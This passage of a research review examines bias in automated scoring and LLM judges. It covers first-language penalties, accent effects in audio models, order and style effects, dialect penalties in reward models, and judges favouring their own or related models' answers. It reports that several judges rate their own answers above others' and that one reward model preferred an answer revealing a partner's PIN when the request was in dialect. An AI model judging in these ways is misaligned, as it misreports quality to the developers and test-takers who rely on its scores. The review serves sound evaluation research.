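| Arabic | 26.9% | 18.1% | −0.24 |
| Japanese | 21.2% | 17.1% | −0.34 |

Speakers of the four European languages scored higher than speakers of the three East Asian languages in every band. The gap was 0.33 points among medium essays, 0.30 among high essays and 0.21 among low ones. Of the essays that ETS rated high, Gemma put 86% of those by German speakers in the high band, but only 52% of those by Japanese speakers.

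### Were the essays matched on ability?

The essays were matched only roughly, because the high band includes essays scored 4 or 5 and the public collection doesn't show which is which. Gayed acknowledges that the offsets could therefore reflect real differences in quality within a band.

The table gives some support to this explanation. The offset closely tracks the share of essays rated high, with a correlation of 0.94 calculated from the published figures. Rough matching would produce such a pattern. With so many German speakers in the high band, those in the medium band are probably near its top, while the Japanese speakers in that band are more evenly spread. Rating error adds to the difference, as it did when Loukina and colleagues matched speakers on a single human mark. But a scorer that used first language as a shortcut could produce the same pattern.

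Some pairs of languages help separate these explanations. German and Hindi speakers had nearly the same proportions of essays rated low, medium and high, but their offsets differed by 0.26. French and Spanish speakers also had similar proportions, and their offsets differed by 0.21. With 1,100 essays per language, chance would typically produce a difference of about 0.04. Unless the essays were distributed very differently within the bands, Gemma's scores differed from the ETS raters' on the relative quality of these groups' writing.

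A rough calculation, which Gayed did not make, also suggests that matching explains only part of the result. It assumes that the marks for each language follow a bell curve and contain as much rating error as Gemma's agreement with the bands allows. Under those assumptions, a fair scorer would favour the European group by at most about 0.11 points in the low band, 0.19 in the medium band and 0.24 in the high band. All three reported gaps were larger. This doesn't show whether Gemma or the raters misjudged the essays, and nobody can measure the disagreement properly unless ETS releases the original marks.

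Gayed rules out one possible cause, the number of training essays from each language. Korean speakers had written 56 of them and Spanish speakers 52, but the two groups had opposite offsets. But that comparison leaves out the marks those essays received, and a model can learn to associate a style of writing with high marks from a few highly rated examples.

An earlier study that Gayed describes found a similar advantage for German speakers. Liu, Qi and Lu (2025) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and tested it on essays by speakers of Chinese, French, German and Spanish. It gave all four groups higher scores than the raters did, and the gap was largest for German speakers, at 0.29 standard deviations. The study compared group averages, so coarse bands of ability can't explain the result, and the usual pull towards the average would have lowered a strong group's scores. But the training essays came from the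 same collection and the same four groups, so the model could easily have learned which groups tended to get high marks.

At equal human marks, the speech scorer that Loukina and colleagues tested also gave German speakers higher scores and Japanese, Korean and Chinese speakers lower ones. Since the same pattern appears in essays, it can arise without an accent penalty.

Results for French exams are more reassuring. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* found no bias by candidates' language of use on any of the three measures of Loukina and colleagues, except in a sample of essays on which the raters agreed only weakly. In that sample, language accounted for 11% to 20% of the variation in the relevant error measures for some scorers. The paper calls this a small bias, although those shares are larger than the 6.2% conditional difference in Loukina's baseline speech scorer.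 The bias appeared in only one of ten training runs, and not at all in a separate collection of essays, so it may be a chance result.

### When the test is about something other than language

A pupil can give the right answer in a science or reading comprehension test while using faulty grammar. Language skill is largely irrelevant to the score in these tests, and the raters' marks for content are a clearer standard than a judgement of someone's English.

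The direction of the bias differs between studies. An automated scorer of German answers from the 2015 PISA reading assessment gave slightly too much credit to pupils who mainly spoke a foreign language at home. It used RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, to turn each answer into numbers, and a separate classifier to score it. The difference was small but statistically significant, and the scorer showed no discernible difference between boys and girls. The pull towards the average could explain the extra credit if these pupils gave weaker answers than the others. *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations* (2026) reports the opposite in physics, where pupils with weak language skills got too little credit for what they understood.

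The amount of training data may also matter. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring*, fine-tuned BERT on American pupils' answers to science questions. They compared the gap between English learners' and other pupils' scores under machine and human marking. The machine did not distort the gap when the training data included about 1,000 or 30,000 answers from learners, but it may have done so with only about 200. In Gayed's study, the 480 training essays included just five by Italian speakers and seven by Telugu speakers, yet both groups had offsets close to zero. Scarcity alone therefore doesn't predict which groups a model will misjudge.

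### A language model and a stopwatch

*Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* combines a prompted language model with measurements of speech. It used 130 recordings of Asian learners in a role-play about a part-time job and compared the automated scores with the average fluency mark from about 80 trained raters.

One part of the scorer, which needs no language model, averages five measures: the share of time spent in silence, the number of words between pauses, words per second, the frequency of long pauses and the speech recogniser's confidence. The other part is DeepSeek, a general-purpose language model. It received a transcript with some information about pauses, but no examples of human marks, and gave a fluency score.

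| Scorer | Rank correlation with average human fluency mark |
|---|---|
| Five measures alone | 0.764 |
| DeepSeek, with overall pause statistics | 0.774 |
| DeepSeek, with the position of each pause | 0.705 |
| DeepSeek, with positions and advice on interpreting them | 0.687 |
| Five measures combined with DeepSeek | 0.818 |

The combination's correlation was 0.054 higher than that of the five measures alone, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.017 to 0.108. DeepSeek's ranking was coarse because it used only about six different scores. This left 27% of the possible pairs of speakers tied, and the five measures separated many of them. Even the version of DeepSeek that did worst on its own raised the combined correlation to 0.815. No version worked from the words alone, so it is unclear how much DeepSeek gained from word choice and grammar.

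DeepSeek had no access to the audio, so an accent could affect it only through the transcript and the pause data. An accent can affect the combined score more directly through the recogniser's confidence, one of the five measures.

The paper checks fairness by first language, but only for the five measures, without DeepSeek. Among the six groups with 18 to 20 people, the correlation with human marks ranged from 0.40 for speakers from Taiwan to 0.94 for Thai speakers. Another four groups had four people each, too few for a stable estimate.

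Correlations from groups this small are very imprecise. The confidence interval for speakers from Taiwan runs from −0.16 to 0.85. If the true correlation were 0.76 in every group, samples of 20 people would usually give correlations between about 0.43 and 0.91. The lowest and highest group correlations fall just outside that range, so chance could explain most of the spread, though perhaps not all.

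Larger groups wouldn't solve the problem, because a correlation doesn't change when a scorer deducts the same amount from everyone in a group. The gap between machine and human scores would be a better check. But with 20 speakers per group and a scorer as accurate as the combined one, the margin of error on that gap would be nearly 0.3 standard deviations, too wide to rule out a penalty that matters.

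### Real voices and audio models

Models that work directly from sound could respond to an accent even when the words are the same. *VIBE* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 such models on recordings of 406 people who had learned English as a second language. Their first languages were Arabic, French, Korean, Mandarin, Russian and Spanish. They all read the same paragraph, so the words could not cause differences between the language groups.

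Each model received the recording with one of five tasks. In the advice task, it suggested three hobbies the speaker might enjoy. In the candidate review, it acted as a personnel manager and assessed the speaker's competence, manner, cultural fit and pay. The other tasks were to write a story, cast an actor and profile a customer in a luxury shop. A second language model then extracted details such as the hobbies or the level of pay from each reply. A human checker agreed with 97.2% of the extractions in a sample.

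Lin and colleagues measured how much the replies differed between groups with a normalised total variation distance:

$$\text{nTVD} = \frac{100}{1-\frac{1}{K}}\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{g=1}^{K}\frac{1}{2}\sum_{v}\left|P_g(v)-\bar P(v)\right|$$

Here $K$ is the number of groups, $P_g(v)$ is the share of group $g$'s replies that contain the value $v$, and $\bar P(v)$ is the average share across groups. If a model suggested hiking to 60% of Spanish speakers and 40% of Korean speakers, and cooking to the rest of each group, the nTVD for those two groups would be 20. It would be 0 if both groups got the same mix of suggestions, and 100 if they had no suggestions in common.

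Averaged over the 12 models, the accent score was 12.29 for advice and 2.31 for candidate review. Differences between the tasks explain much of this gap. The advice prompt instructed the model to use the "implicit context from the audio", and the model had many possible hobbies to choose from. In the candidate review, most models chose average competence and average pay. Four models scored zero, which can happen when a model gives everyone the same assessment. Lin and colleagues warn that a low score may mean that a model ignored the speaker, which doesn't show that it would treat speakers fairly if its answers varied.

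The measure also tends to be higher for tasks with more varied answers, even if accent has no effect. With about 68 speakers per group, a model that chose at random between two equally likely answers would score about 5, and one that chose among ten would score about 16. Lin and colleagues therefore tested each result by randomly reassigning speakers to language groups 10,000 times. Six of the 12 models had a statistically significant accent effect for advice, but only one did for candidate review.

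The team repeated the test on L2-ARCTIC, the 24-learner collection that several recogniser audits had also used. Average scores were again higher for advice (8.25) than for candidate review (1.97). The models also ranked similarly by accent effect on the two collections, with a rank correlation of 0.76. Some of that agreement may reflect how varied each model's answers were, since more varied answers raise the score on both collections.

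The results for individual tasks agreed less well. On L2-ARCTIC, seven of the 12 models showed a significant accent effect in candidate review, the same number as for advice. The effects in candidate review were small, but they undermine the idea that a professional setting prevents models from responding to accents. Small differences may have been easier to detect on L2-ARCTIC because each speaker had read 400 sentences rather than a single paragraph.

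Other experiments have found weaker effects. Wei, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Ear of the Listener*, gave nine models spoken multiple-choice questions and found them fairly robust to speakers' demographic characteristics but highly sensitive to the language of the question and the order of the options. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) found no significant difference by accent in the quality of speech models' replies when it pooled the models, but the differences were clearer within individual models. LFM2-Audio gave its most helpful replies to speakers with a southern British accent and its least helpful to speakers with an Eastern European one.

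None of these experiments tested proficiency scoring. A proficiency score can be too high or too low, but there is no correct answer against which to check a hobby suggested to a Korean speaker. A model might suggest different hobbies to speakers with different accents and still grade their English fairly. It might also treat them alike in conversation but penalise one of them when given a rubric.

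Nobody appears to have published a comparison of a general-purpose audio model's proficiency scores across speakers' first languages. The closest work is by Labroo and colleagues, who looked for first-language information inside a purpose-built scorer based on Whisper. A direct test would need recordings with reliable human marks and far more than 20 speakers of each first language.

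## Experiments that edit an answer before an LLM judge sees it

Producing the same spoken answer in two accents takes a speaker who can do both convincingly, or a synthesiser that changes only the accent. Written answers are much easier to control, because a researcher can change only one word and give both versions to an LLM judge.

Two kinds of edit are useful. A surface edit leaves the substance unchanged, so the verdict should stay the same. A substantive edit slightly changes what the answer claims, so the verdict should change. Suppose a new method improved flood forecasts in one river basin in most of the years tested, and the judge must decide whether a sentence claims more than this evidence supports.

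| Edit | Sentence | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | The method may improve forecasts in this basin. | Supported |
| Clause order (surface) | In this basin, the method may improve forecasts. | Supported |
| Wider scope (substantive) | The method may improve forecasts in all basins. | Claims too much |
| Stronger commitment (substantive) | The method consistently improves forecasts in this basin. | Claims too much |

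A judge that accepts the first sentence but rejects the second is responding to word order, while one that accepts all four has failed to detect two changes in meaning.

### Invariance and construct sensitivity

In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges on edits like these in four domains. One language model wrote the edits, and a model from a different family checked them. Three people then compared each original with its edited version, without knowing which was which, and decided whether either claimed more than the evidence supported. They labelled 478 pairs, and any two of them agreed about 85% of the time. The researchers kept an edit only if a majority confirmed its intended effect, which left 246 substantive and 96 surface edits.

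They measured two probabilities. *Invariance*, $S$, is the probability that a judge's verdict stays the same after a surface edit. *Construct sensitivity*, $R$, is the probability that it changes after a substantive one:

$$S = \Pr[J(x) = J(T_{\text{surface}}x)], \qquad R = \Pr[J(x) \neq J(T_{\text{substance}}x)]$$

Here $J(x)$ is the verdict on answer $x$, and $T$ is an edit.

Neither invariance nor sensitivity is enough alone to evaluate a judge. A judge that accepts everything has perfect invariance and no sensitivity, while one that changes its verdict after any edit has the reverse. Averaging the two measures hides this difference, since both judges average 0.5. It also hides differences between less extreme judges. A judge with $S = 0.945$ and $R = 0.319$ has the same average as one with 0.632 on both, but the second changes its verdict after more than a third of harmless edits.

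Chen and colleagues used a cut-off to convert the judges' grades into verdicts. Moving the cut-off can raise one measure while lowering the other, so they compared the judges at settings where each had an invariance of at least 0.90. On average, $S$ was 0.945 and $R$ was 0.319. This means the judges changed their verdicts after 5.5% of surface edits and 31.9% of substantive ones, so they missed about two thirds of the substantive changes.

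Sensitivity ranged from 0.093 for Llama 4 Scout to 0.561 for Claude Haiku 4.5. All seven judges were small or inexpensive models, so the best judges available in late 2026 may do better. Claude Haiku 4.5 also repeated its grade only 41% of the time when it graded the same item again. Random variation probably explains little of its sensitivity, though, because its verdict changed after only 8% of surface edits, and random variation would have changed those verdicts too.

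The judges were best at detecting stronger quantifiers, such as "all" in place of "some", and extensions of a claim to a neighbouring subject (0.445 for each). They were worst at detecting the removal of a hedge such as "may" (0.210). On average, they responded more to edits that widened a claim's scope (0.383) than to edits that strengthened its commitment (0.262). All seven judges showed this difference, although for one it was only 0.003. The researchers afterwards tried another way of grouping the edits, which explained the results slightly better.

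The value of 0.319 could be too low, because a judge may lower its grade for an overclaim, but not by enough to cross the cut-off. It could also be too high, because $R$ counts any change of verdict, even one in the wrong direction. The value of 0.945 covers only edits to formatting, formality and clause order. Chen and colleagues had planned to include edits that lengthened the wording, but their annotators couldn't agree on whether these left the claim unchanged.

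In the abstract, the researchers also say that asking a model to be accurate affects the two kinds of overclaiming in opposite ways, but they have not yet run that experiment.

### Predicting the right answer from its surface

Developers usually test LLM judges on public sets of paired answers, in which each pair has a label for the better answer. Chen and colleagues tested how many of these labels simple classifiers could reproduce from length, punctuation and similar counts, and from short sequences of characters. Guessing would reproduce 50%. The classifiers reproduced 54.7% of the labels in RM-Bench, 62.4% in both RewardBench and RewardBench 2, and 67.4% in MT-Bench, where the labels are human votes. Agreement with 67% of MT-Bench votes is therefore no evidence that a judge can assess anything beyond these surface features.

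The result means that a judge could rely on surface features and still look moderately accurate. The labels could still be correct, because good answers may really be longer, just as better English speakers say more in a timed test. Character sequences also contain pieces of words, so the classifiers had some access to content.

Removing one shortcut can create another. RewardBench tries to stop judges from benefiting from a preference for long answers, but always choosing the shorter answer in the benchmark is right 59.7% of the time.

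### Length, formatting and answer order

When a judge compares two answers, their order should not matter. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, showed 21 LLM judges pairs of answers from MT-Bench in both orders. A judge unaffected by order would choose the first answer half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 was within half a percentage point of that, GPT-5.4 was 8.3 points away, and Qwen 3 8B was 19.2 points away, which means Qwen chose one position 69% of the time.

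Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the second-largest order effect, and Qwen 3 8B were also highly consistent when they judged the same pairs again, so they were reliable but not valid. A developer can cancel much of this order bias by running each comparison in both orders, but accent bias has no equivalent remedy.

Norman and colleagues found almost no preference for longer answers, with a correlation between the difference in length and the verdict below 0.011 for every judge, whereas research from 2023 had reported large effects. However, the answers they compared differed in quality as well as length, so a judge that rewarded complete answers and penalised padding could also produce a correlation near zero.

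Editing an answer before it is judged gives more direct evidence. Rodrigues (2026), in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, had two Claude models fact-check travel and software plans, then check them again after an edit to their length or formatting.

| Edit | Judges | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Added a paragraph with no facts | Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.3%, 2.5% |
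| Removed formatting marks | Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.9%, 2.9% |
| Changed formatting | Seven judges of scientific claims | 2.9% |
| Made the wording more formal | Seven judges of scientific claims | 5.3% |
| Reordered clauses | Seven judges of scientific claims | 8.4% |

These effects are small, but the tasks involved fairly narrow questions about facts and evidence. Length and formatting could matter more when a judge has to choose the better of two essays or chatbot replies.

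### Confident and non-native English in research papers

The closest counterpart to an accent experiment rewrites one text in both native-like and non-native English. *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) did this with 504 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and also made a confident and a hedged version of each. Claude Opus 5 did all the rewriting, with instructions to preserve the scientific content, and six LLMs reviewed each version separately.

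In one example, a task is "no straightforward matter" in the native-like version and "difficult" in the non-native one. The hedged versions used phrases such as "appears challenging". The table gives the percentage of papers for which each version scored higher overall; the rest were ties.

| Reviewer | Native-like higher | Non-native higher | Confident higher | Hedged higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
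| GPT-5.5 | 17% | 14% | 20% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% | 21% | 40% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 33% | 32% | 36% | 27% |
| Gemma 3 | 24% | 19% | 52% | 9% |
| Qwen3 VL | 19% | 17% | 36% | 10% |
| GLM-4.7 | 37% | 34% | 55% | 19% |

None of the differences between native-like and non-native versions was statistically significant. To check whether the versions were too similar, Macharla Vasu and colleagues told three of the reviewers to give substantial weight to linguistic style. All three then favoured the native-like versions, GPT-5.5 by almost seven to one. The reviewers could therefore respond to the difference, but it had little effect on their scores under ordinary instructions.

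However, the signs of non-native writing were mild. The non-native versions had a narrower vocabulary and less varied sentences, but the researchers deliberately kept them free of grammatical errors. The result therefore provides little evidence about papers with missing articles or wrong prepositions, which are common in learners' writing.

All six LLM reviewers significantly preferred the confident versions to the hedged ones, mostly because the hedged ones did badly. All six scored the hedged versions below the original papers, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly above the originals. The hedged versions had 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals, and a human reviewer might also find that much hedging tiresome.

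Confident wording also changed some decisions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the confident versions an average score of 4.6 and the hedged ones 4.2, with an acceptance threshold of 4.5. For 21.0% of papers, it accepted only the confident version, and for 2.8%, only the hedged one. Qwen3 VL's average scores differed by a similar amount (8.0 and 7.7), but its decisions almost never changed because it accepted nearly everything.

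### Learners' emails and African American Language

The penalty is clearer in real learners' writing. *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara, 2026) used emails written by learners of Japanese, for example to ask for a deadline extension, and native speakers' rewrites of the same emails. Six LLMs and 1,536 Japanese people read the emails and rated the writers on five-point scales, without being told anything about the writers.

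The human raters scored learners 1.11 points lower on fluency, 0.57 lower on qualities such as intelligence and competence, and 0.49 lower on qualities such as warmth and trustworthiness. All six LLMs also rated learners lower on all three scales. GPT-5.4's gaps were close to the human ones for fluency (0.95) and competence (0.62). Every model had a smaller gap for warmth than the human raters did.

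The LLMs' ratings also differed by the learners' first language, while the human ratings did not differ significantly. Orita and colleagues suggest that the models respond to finer details of the text. A simpler explanation is that the human ratings were noisier. Each email had only about four human raters, whose ratings varied, whereas each model gave one repeatable rating. The same small difference between groups would therefore be easier to detect in the models' ratings.

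Dialect experiments give less consistent results. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models, which score answers by how likely people are to prefer them and are used to train other language models. The researchers used rules to translate questions and answers from mainstream American English into African American Language. After translation, the models' agreement with the original preferences fell by 4 percentage points on average. One model correctly gave the higher score to a refusal when the request for a partner's iPhone PIN was in mainstream English. When the question became "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it gave the higher score to an answer that included a PIN.

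All 17 models also gave higher scores to the mainstream version of the same answer. But on pairs of texts written by people, only six models scored the mainstream version higher, while nine scored the African American Language version higher and two showed no significant difference. The models may have penalised awkward text as well as dialect, because rule-based translation can produce sentences that nobody would write. In an earlier evaluation of some of the rules, speakers of African American Language rated the results only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness. The human-written pairs have a different weakness, because they were mostly tweets and Mire and colleagues had to score them without a question.

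In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) also found that whether reward models score dialect higher or lower than standard English depends on the material. The models scored individual words found only in the dialect higher than words found only in standard English. When they scored whole chains of reasoning, the size of any penalty varied with the task and the model.

### The same answers in 23 languages

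Translating an answer into another language changes it much more than an accent does, and affects scores in the opposite direction. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave four LLM judges and four reward models the same questions and answers in 23 languages, translated by professionals. The judges' average scores differed by up to about half a point on a five-point scale. Hindi and Hebrew answers scored highest, while Italian, French and Spanish ones were near the bottom. The reward models scored English answers lowest.

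In general, answers scored higher in languages with less text on the web. Zhou and colleagues suspected that models give higher scores when they are less certain what good writing looks like. Scores did rise with the models' uncertainty about the text, but language still made a difference after the researchers allowed for that. The judges' instructions were also translated into each language, which might have affected their scores. Translation can't explain the same pattern in the reward models, which had no instructions.

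The usual accuracy check does not detect this bias. If a judge adds half a point to every Ukrainian answer, the better of two Ukrainian answers still wins. One reward model chose the better answer in 93% of English pairs and 87% of Ukrainian pairs from a safety benchmark. But with the same cut-off score for both languages, it accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. A developer who used that cut-off to filter harmful text would let much more of it through in Ukrainian. Correlations between human and machine scores miss a constant accent penalty for much the same reason.

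Verdicts can also become less consistent. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared verdicts on matching answers across languages. It reports much lower consistency for languages with little training data, and no improvement with larger models.

### Judges that see other people's answers

Researchers can also leave an answer unchanged and vary what the judge sees beside it, much as Kang and Rubin did when they changed the photograph shown during a lecture. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, had a language model answer a factual question, read six replies under people's names, and answer again. The replies were all correct, all wrong or evenly split. Judges then rated the second answer from 1 to 5, once without seeing the replies and once with them.

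On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, Mistral-7B tended to rate an answer higher when the replies shown beside it were correct and lower when those replies were wrong. Four other judges, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini, did the opposite, and Qwen2.5-7B's ratings changed little. The opposite pattern might arise because a decent answer looks better beside six wrong ones, but the experiment did not test this.

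The replies also affected the answers. Support for one false claim rose from 14.2% with no replies to 32.6% after six wrong ones. If a judge sees the whole conversation, a change in its ratings can therefore come from a worse answer, the judge's reaction to the other replies, or both.

Many of the ratings were poor measures of correctness. Even without the replies, the four judges that rated answers to all three sets of questions agreed only weakly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.235 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Guerra and colleagues also had them rate answers already known to be right or wrong. The right answers averaged 3.91 and the wrong ones 2.32, a gap of 1.59 points. The gap grew to 3.30 when the judges also received the correct answer. Without the correct answer, judges had more reason to rely on clues other than the content of the answer they were rating.

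### A judge that counted reports of errors as errors

A judge can also apply its instructions consistently and still measure the wrong thing. Rodrigues studied teams of three AI agents that planned a trip together. The instructions for the agent that handled bookings named the wrong destination. An LLM judge checked the agents' messages and counted any statement incompatible with the facts as a hallucination.

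Suppose Barcelona is the correct city, and an agent writes that "the booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona". The agent has caught a teammate's mistake, but the judge counts a hallucination because the message contains the wrong city.

When every agent could read its teammates' messages, the measured hallucination rate nearly doubled. An earlier version of the study had interpreted a similar rise as contamination, with one agent's error spreading to the others. Rodrigues then had three judges from different companies separate errors an agent asserted from errors it only reported.

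| Measure (share of facts) | No shared messages | All messages shared | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original judge's count | 0.289 | 0.554 | +0.265 |
| New judges: asserted or reported errors | 0.273 | 0.473 | +0.200 |
| New judges: asserted errors only | 0.125 | 0.104 | −0.021 |

The last difference is not statistically significant. Of 50 messages from the booking agent's teammates, 49 attributed the wrong destination to someone else and none asserted it. Rodrigues withdrew the claim of contamination.

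A more accurate judge would not have prevented the mistake, since even the three new judges reproduced most of the original increase when Rodrigues counted every mention of an error. Agreement among judges could not reveal the problem, just as agreement among raters cannot reveal a prejudice they share. Counting every mention also affected the comparison, because agents that can read one another's messages have more mistakes to report.

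The corrected result is less certain than the flaw in the original count, because people have not yet checked the new labels and all the messages came from one experimental set-up. In 40 later trials per condition, asserted errors fell by 0.051 when two Claude judges both had to identify an error for it to count, but rose by 0.016 when one judge was enough.

### When style is part of the construct

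A style edit is harmless only if the style is irrelevant to what the judge is supposed to assess. Replacing plain words with jargon makes an explanation for beginners worse, even if every fact stays the same. Making a sentence more formal should affect a verdict on whether it sounds friendly, but not on whether it overclaims. The same distinction applies to the ratings of Japanese emails, where a learner's mistakes are a fair reason for a lower fluency score but weak evidence of how intelligent the learner is.

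Hedging is harder to classify as style or substance. Macharla Vasu and colleagues treat it as style, so they count lower scores for hedged papers as bias. Chen and colleagues consider "may improve" and "improves" different claims, and a judge that ignores the difference fails their test. Their view is more convincing for a single scientific claim, since a hedge indicates how strong the evidence is. For a whole paper, a judge should lower the score if the hedges make it hard to read or understate good evidence, but not simply because the authors are cautious.

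Automatic checks of meaning can't settle such cases. Macharla Vasu and colleagues used numerical representations of meaning to compare each rewritten paper with the original. The hedged versions scored 0.998 out of 1 for similarity despite having about nine times as many hedges, so this measure barely detects the difference between "may improve" and "improves".

Human checks are slower, but they can catch edits that change more than the researcher intended. When Chen and colleagues tried to lengthen sentences without changing their claims, the language model added phrases such as "as is well known", which assert that something is widely accepted. In 67% of pairs in the first batch, most annotators thought that one version claimed more than the evidence supported. After the researchers filtered out such phrases, the figure fell to 11%. Without the human check, they would have mistaken a judge's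 correct response to those phrases for length bias.

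## Applying matched comparisons to LLM judges

Editing an answer shows how a judge responds to one change at a time, but developers mostly use judges to compare models, whose answers differ in many ways. An auditor can treat the model that wrote an answer much as test researchers treat a speaker's first language, by checking whether equally good answers from different models get equal scores.

### A worked example

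Suppose two models answer the same 100 exam questions, and a judge without the answer key passes or fails each answer.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60 | 40 |
| Correct answers that pass | 57 (95%) | 38 (95%) |
| Wrong answers | 40 | 60 |
| Wrong answers that pass | 12 (30%) | 12 (20%) |
| All answers that pass | 69 | 50 |
| Inflation | +9 | +10 |
| Share of passed answers that are correct | 83% | 76% |

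The judge is one and a half times as likely to pass a wrong answer if A wrote it, but the totals show no sign of favouritism towards A. The judge adds 9 points to A's result and 10 to B's, so its gap of 19 points between the models is close to the true gap of 20. The increases are similar because B gives more wrong answers, so the judge has more chances to pass one of B's by mistake. Comparing the models on wrong answers alone reveals the difference, just as comparing test-takers within the same ability band does in an analysis of differential item functioning.

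The 19-point gap is close to the true gap because two errors nearly cancel. A judge that passed 20% of each model's wrong answers would pass 65 of A's answers and 50 of B's. That 15-point gap is too small, because a judge's mistakes tend to make models look more alike. The extra leniency towards A's wrong answers adds 4 points. If both models had 50 correct answers, there would be no true gap to shrink, and the extra leniency would make A appear 5 points better.

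An auditor who checked only passing answers might even conclude that the judge was too hard on A, since more of A's passing answers are correct. As with the simulated speech scorers, measures of bias can conflict when groups differ in average quality.

### Do judges favour their own answers?

Research from 2024 reported that language models could recognise and favour their own text. But a judge may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compared the scores that ten recent judges gave to their own work and to that of other models. The raw differences ranged from +1.09 points for Kimi K2.6 to −0.90 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the apparent self-preference disappeared in the controlled comparison.

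*Beyond the Surface* (2025) proposed comparing a judge's verdict on its own answer with a "gold" judgement, an independent estimate of the answer's quality. This shows whether the judge overrates its own answers, but not whether it favours them, because the judge might also overrate equally bad answers from another model.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added that comparison. For questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than another model's, they measured the probability that the judge voted for its own answer. They then replaced the judge's answer with a third model's inferior answer to the same question and measured the probability that the judge voted for the replacement. They counted only the difference between the two probabilities as self-preference.

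On a set of maths problems, for example, Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 33%. In the control, where the wrong answers came from another model, the probability was almost 5 points higher, so the 33% is not evidence of self-preference. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, with 37,448 pairs of answers, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control.

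The 10.4% is an average in which negative results offset positive ones, so it understates the effect for some judges. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions about many subjects, Llama 3.3 70B still favoured its own wrong answers by 23 points and Qwen 2.5 72B by 19.

A judge might favour its own wrong answer because it would make the same mistake again. For example, a judge that would name Sydney as the capital of Australia may accept "Sydney" from any source but reject "Melbourne". Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using answers from a third model that contained the same mistake as the judge's answer. The results were similar, though less precise.

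### Eight current models as judges of medical answers

Most of the models in that experiment date from 2024 or earlier. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models on 620 questions from practising American doctors. Each model answered every question, then ranked all eight answers and scored them from 0 to 5 without being told which model had written each one.

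The main measure compares the rank a model gives its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges give that answer. Because both ranks are for the same answer, writing well does not by itself make a model appear to prefer its own answers.

| Model | Average rank from itself | Average rank from other judges | Places gained | Score from itself minus score from others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
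| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 | +0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 | 0.00 |

(Rank 1 is best. The average ranks follow from the published win rates and places gained.)

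All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. But GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than the other judges did, even though it ranked them near the top. This can happen when a judge scores all answers strictly.

The ranking measure limits how much self-preference the strongest model can show. The other judges gave Claude Opus 5 an average rank of 2.0, so it could gain at most about one place by judging itself, and it gained 0.97. That result therefore can't show that Claude Opus 5 favours itself less than GPT-5.6 Sol does.

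Hiding who wrote each answer would have achieved little here. When Ansari and colleagues showed the names for 200 of the questions, the average gain for a judge's own model fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. Removing the scoring criteria didn't help either. In simulated consultations with patients, judges still raised their own model by between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

It is unclear how much of this is error. The other judges' average doesn't measure medical quality, because judges can share a bias just as human raters can share a prejudice, and GPT-5.6 Sol may notice something that the rest miss. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers when the results came out. The measure is also slightly too high, because each outside judge that moves its own answer up pushes the others down. Correcting for this would reduce the average from 1.22 places to about 1.07.

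These results need not contradict those of Roytburg and colleagues. A model's style can influence a ranking more in a long medical answer than in a multiple-choice answer, and the studies used different models as judges.

### Preference for relatives

A developer can avoid self-preference by not letting a model judge its own answers, but the judge may still favour other models from the same family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four open-weight families compare pairs of answers, and no judge saw its own text. They measured support, the average share of comparisons a judge awarded to a family, with a tie counting as half.

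A better way to measure whether a judge favors its own model family is to compare the support that family's answers get from that judge with the support they get from other judges. The most obvious measure instead subtracts a judge's average support for other families from its support for its own. This is misleading because a good judge of quality gives more support to strong families. In these data, the measure had a correlation of 0.95 with the families' ability.

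| Family | Support from own family's judge | Support from other judges | Difference (points) | Obvious measure (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | +7.6 | +16.0 |
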